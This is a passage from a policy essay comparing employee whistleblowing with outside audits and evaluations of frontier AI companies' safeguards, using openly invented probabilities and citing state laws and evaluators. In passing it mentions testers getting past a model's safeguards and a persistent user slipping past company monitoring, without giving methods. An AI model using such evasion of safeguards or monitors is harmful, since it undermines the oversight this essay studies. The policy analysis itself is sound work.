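| Consequences | Depend on who receives it | Published report; possible penalties | Published findings; OpenAI decides what to change |

Employees' clearest advantage over outside auditors is timing. If a developer completes its yearly audit in January 2029 and releases a model in February, the next audit might not examine that model until January 2030, when the company may already have replaced it. An employee who got past the model's safeguards 12 times in testing could report it the same day.

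Unlike employee disclosures, outside reviews take place even if no employee is worried. Reviewers could also compare companies. An employee who tests her company's filter knows how often it fails, but she may not know whether competitors' filters fail 1% or 10% of the time. An evaluator who had worked at several companies would know. However, Reuters reported in October that the companies and evaluators were discussing a rule against evaluators working inside two companies at once, to stop them from taking secrets to a rival. Such a rule would make comparison harder.

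An outside reviewer's conclusions would still be uncertain. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the particular settings a test covered.

An employee may lose her job and her equity for reporting, while an auditor risks losing next year's contract, a milder threat that recurs every year. Illinois bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but the company can still hire a different auditor next time.

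### The chance that a report stops a weak safeguard

A simple calculation shows where employee reporting is most likely to fail. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a weak safeguard. The following chances are invented, and each assumes that the previous steps have happened:

- 0.9 that someone inside the company knows about the weakness;
- 0.5 that they judge the safeguard inadequate;
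- 0.3 that they report it;
- 0.5 that the recipient can assess the report;
- 0.3 that the recipient acts before the release.

The chance that a report leads to action in time is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. The next table shows what happens if better legal protection raises the chance of reporting to 0.9, if a more capable recipient raises each of the last two chances to 0.9, or if both changes happen.

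| | Recipient as described | More capable recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 chance of reporting | 2% | 11% |
| 0.9 chance of reporting | 6% | 33% |

Better protection for whistleblowers adds about 4 percentage points if the recipient of their reports stays the same and about 22 if the recipient is more capable. A legislature that protects whistleblowers without giving anyone the expertise and power to act on their reports therefore loses most of the possible benefit.

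Which reform yields the largest gain depends on the invented numbers. If the chance of reporting were 0.05, raising it to 0.9 would multiply the result by 18, while improving the recipient would multiply it by 5.4. Nobody has measured these chances at an AI company, so the table can't be used to decide which reform should come first.

Even with perfect reporting and a perfect recipient, the result would rise only to 45%, because half the time the people who know about the weakness think the safeguard is good enough. The maximum would be lower at a company that hires and promotes people who share its view of risk. An outside reviewer is useful here even if nothing is secret, because they may look at the same evidence and disagree.

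The model leaves out cases where several employees know. Suppose five people judge the safeguard inadequate and each has a 0.3 chance of reporting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, which raises the overall result from 2% to nearly 6%. But colleagues tend to stay silent for the same reasons. They have the same contract and managers, and they may all have watched the company dismiss someone who spoke up. If all five would make the same choice, the chance of a report stays at 30%. The true figure is probably in between.

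Counting only the releases that reports stop leaves out deterrence. If 20 of 100 planned releases had weak safeguards, fear of a report might make managers fix five of them beforehand. With a 2% chance of stopping each of the remaining 15, reports would stop an average of only 0.3. Deterrence could therefore matter more than the reports themselves. But it also depends partly on who receives the reports, because managers have little to fear from a report they expect to have no effect.

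### The case for relying on employees

Employees see evidence that a company need not show an auditor. An audit begins with documents, and a company that wants to hide a problem can leave it out of them or never write it down. Koch et al. argue that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest." An employee who attended a meeting knows what managers said there, including any reasons they gave for not running a test.

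Reports also take little time to write. Apollo's work at OpenAI will take six people four months, and it covers only part of the risk from the company's models. An employee can write a report in an afternoon about something she already knows. This comparison leaves out any retaliation she faces and the work of the agency that investigates, but an agency needs to investigate only where someone has raised a concern.

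Wiblin argues more broadly for pressure from insiders, journalists and campaigners. He thinks they have achieved remarkable results with modest effort, and that events may move too fast for legislation. He argues that many people at AI companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing talented staff who decide they are working for the wrong side. His argument fits OpenAI's quick retreat over exit contracts in 2024 much better than it fits the warnings about safeguards, few of which have led to a visible change.

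Employees are probably most effective at deterring lies. A manager who wants to publish a false result has to worry about everyone who saw the real one, since they can recognise the falsehood without making a difficult judgement about risk. In the calculation, the 0.5 chance of judging the safeguard inadequate would be replaced by a chance close to 1 of recognising that the statement is untrue. A yearly audit also deters lies, but the company knows roughly when the auditor will arrive and can prepare, whereas it cannot know which employee will report or when.

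No American law will require anyone outside a frontier developer to review its safeguards until the first audits in Illinois in 2028. Until then, employees also provide a check on safeguards at companies outside the reach of European law.

### The case against relying on employees

The main objection to replacing outside review with employee disclosures is that nobody can plan which safeguards employees will report. Most of the known cases come from a few companies, above all OpenAI. A developer with a small, loyal safety team might never produce a report, and the lack of reports would not show whether its safeguards were excellent or terrible. Passengers would not accept aircraft being inspected only when an engineer complained.

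Relying on employees also makes public safety depend on private sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo could risk losing his equity, but a colleague with a mortgage, or a visa that depends on her job, might reasonably decide that she could not. It is unfair to put this burden on a few people when their employer profits from the release and everyone else benefits from stopping it. An auditor can report the same weakness as part of the job, without making that sacrifice.

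Employees may also mistake a disagreement for wrongdoing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of 100 safeguards are inadequate and the other 90 are adequate, and that employees misjudge one in five of each kind. They would object to 8 of the inadequate safeguards and 18 of the adequate ones, so 18 of their 26 objections would be mistaken even if every employee was competent and honest. An agency that treated each objection as evidence of misconduct would usually accuse managers who had made a reasonable decision. If it learned to ignore objections, it would miss the 8 that were right.

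An outside reviewer makes mistakes too, but can hear the managers' reasons, look at the monitoring and publish a method that others can criticise. A reviewer can also tell a company that its safeguard is weak without accusing anyone, whereas an employee who says the same thing to an authority will probably seem to be making an accusation, even if she doesn't intend to.

The risk of leaks is a weaker objection to employee disclosures. A newspaper report on a filter's weaknesses could help an attacker, but neither SB 53 nor Illinois's audit would send the evidence to a newspaper. Outside reviewers could also leak secrets, so replacing employees' reports with reviews would not remove the risk, and whoever receives the information would still have to keep it safe.

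### Why each depends on the other

Reviewers need employees to tell them where to look. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A confirmatory reviewer can examine the tester's log and agree that 12 of 400 attempts succeeded without knowing that the company's monitoring failed to catch a persistent user in a separate trial. An employee who mentioned that trial could change the reviewer's conclusion. Staff can also help with independent tests by explaining which questions the filter handles badly. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviewing employees, according to Tom's Guide.

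The current arrangements make conversations between employees and outside reviewers difficult. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That protection is useful, but readers still would not learn what the employee said. Reuters reported that another measure under discussion would have laboratory staff watch embedded teams as they work. An employee with doubts about a safeguard is unlikely to raise them in front of an observer from her own company.

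Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI, one of whom had worked with METR, warned in a letter quoted by Financial Express that "fear and unclear rules" weaken third-party accountability. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Both claims can be true, since an employee might happily help an evaluator run an agreed test but be afraid to mention a problem outside the test's scope.

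Employees also need reviewers who can judge what they report. At the moment, a tester who objects to the 3% can take her objection to managers who have already made up their minds or to an authority that may have no biologist. A competent reviewer could check within days whether the monitoring compensates for the weak filter. If it did, the tester would have an answer from someone who had no part in the decision. If it did not, the reviewer could help her prove her case. Reviewers could handle many of the honest disagreements that make a poor basis for a legal complaint.

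The calculation treats the chance of a report and the quality of its recipient as separate, but employees might be more willing to risk reporting to a trusted expert who they expect will understand them. If so, a better recipient would raise the third number as well as the last two.

Illinois comes closest to combining audits with reporting, but its law barely connects them. The auditor has a right to materials, and the audit provision does not mention interviews with staff. The yearly audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, while employees' reports come under a different section, so the auditor appears to have no duty to check whether the company answered them. Three changes would help, there and in California:

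- giving auditors and evaluators the right to speak to staff in private;
- letting them read the reports that employees make through the anonymous channel;
- adding them to the recipients of protected disclosures, so that telling an evaluator about a weak filter is as safe as telling the Attorney General.

Companies may object that the last change would let any employee hand secrets to an outside firm. Legislators could limit it to reviewers who are registered with the state or whom the company has already given access under a confidentiality agreement. These reviewers could examine the evidence without publishing it, which would be safer than leaving a frustrated employee to consider going to the press.

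Even together, employee reports and outside reviews would not settle how weak a safeguard must be to count as inadequate. California's verification organisations might eventually help, because the state will judge them partly on how they choose metrics for assessing risk. Suppose several of them concluded that a biological filter should fail in fewer than 1% of attempts. SB 813 creates no liability for missing such a standard, and the company in variant A would not break SB 53 by releasing its model. But the tester could cite the figure as a reasonable ground for her belief, and her managers would have to explain why they had accepted three times the maximum failure rate that independent experts recommend.
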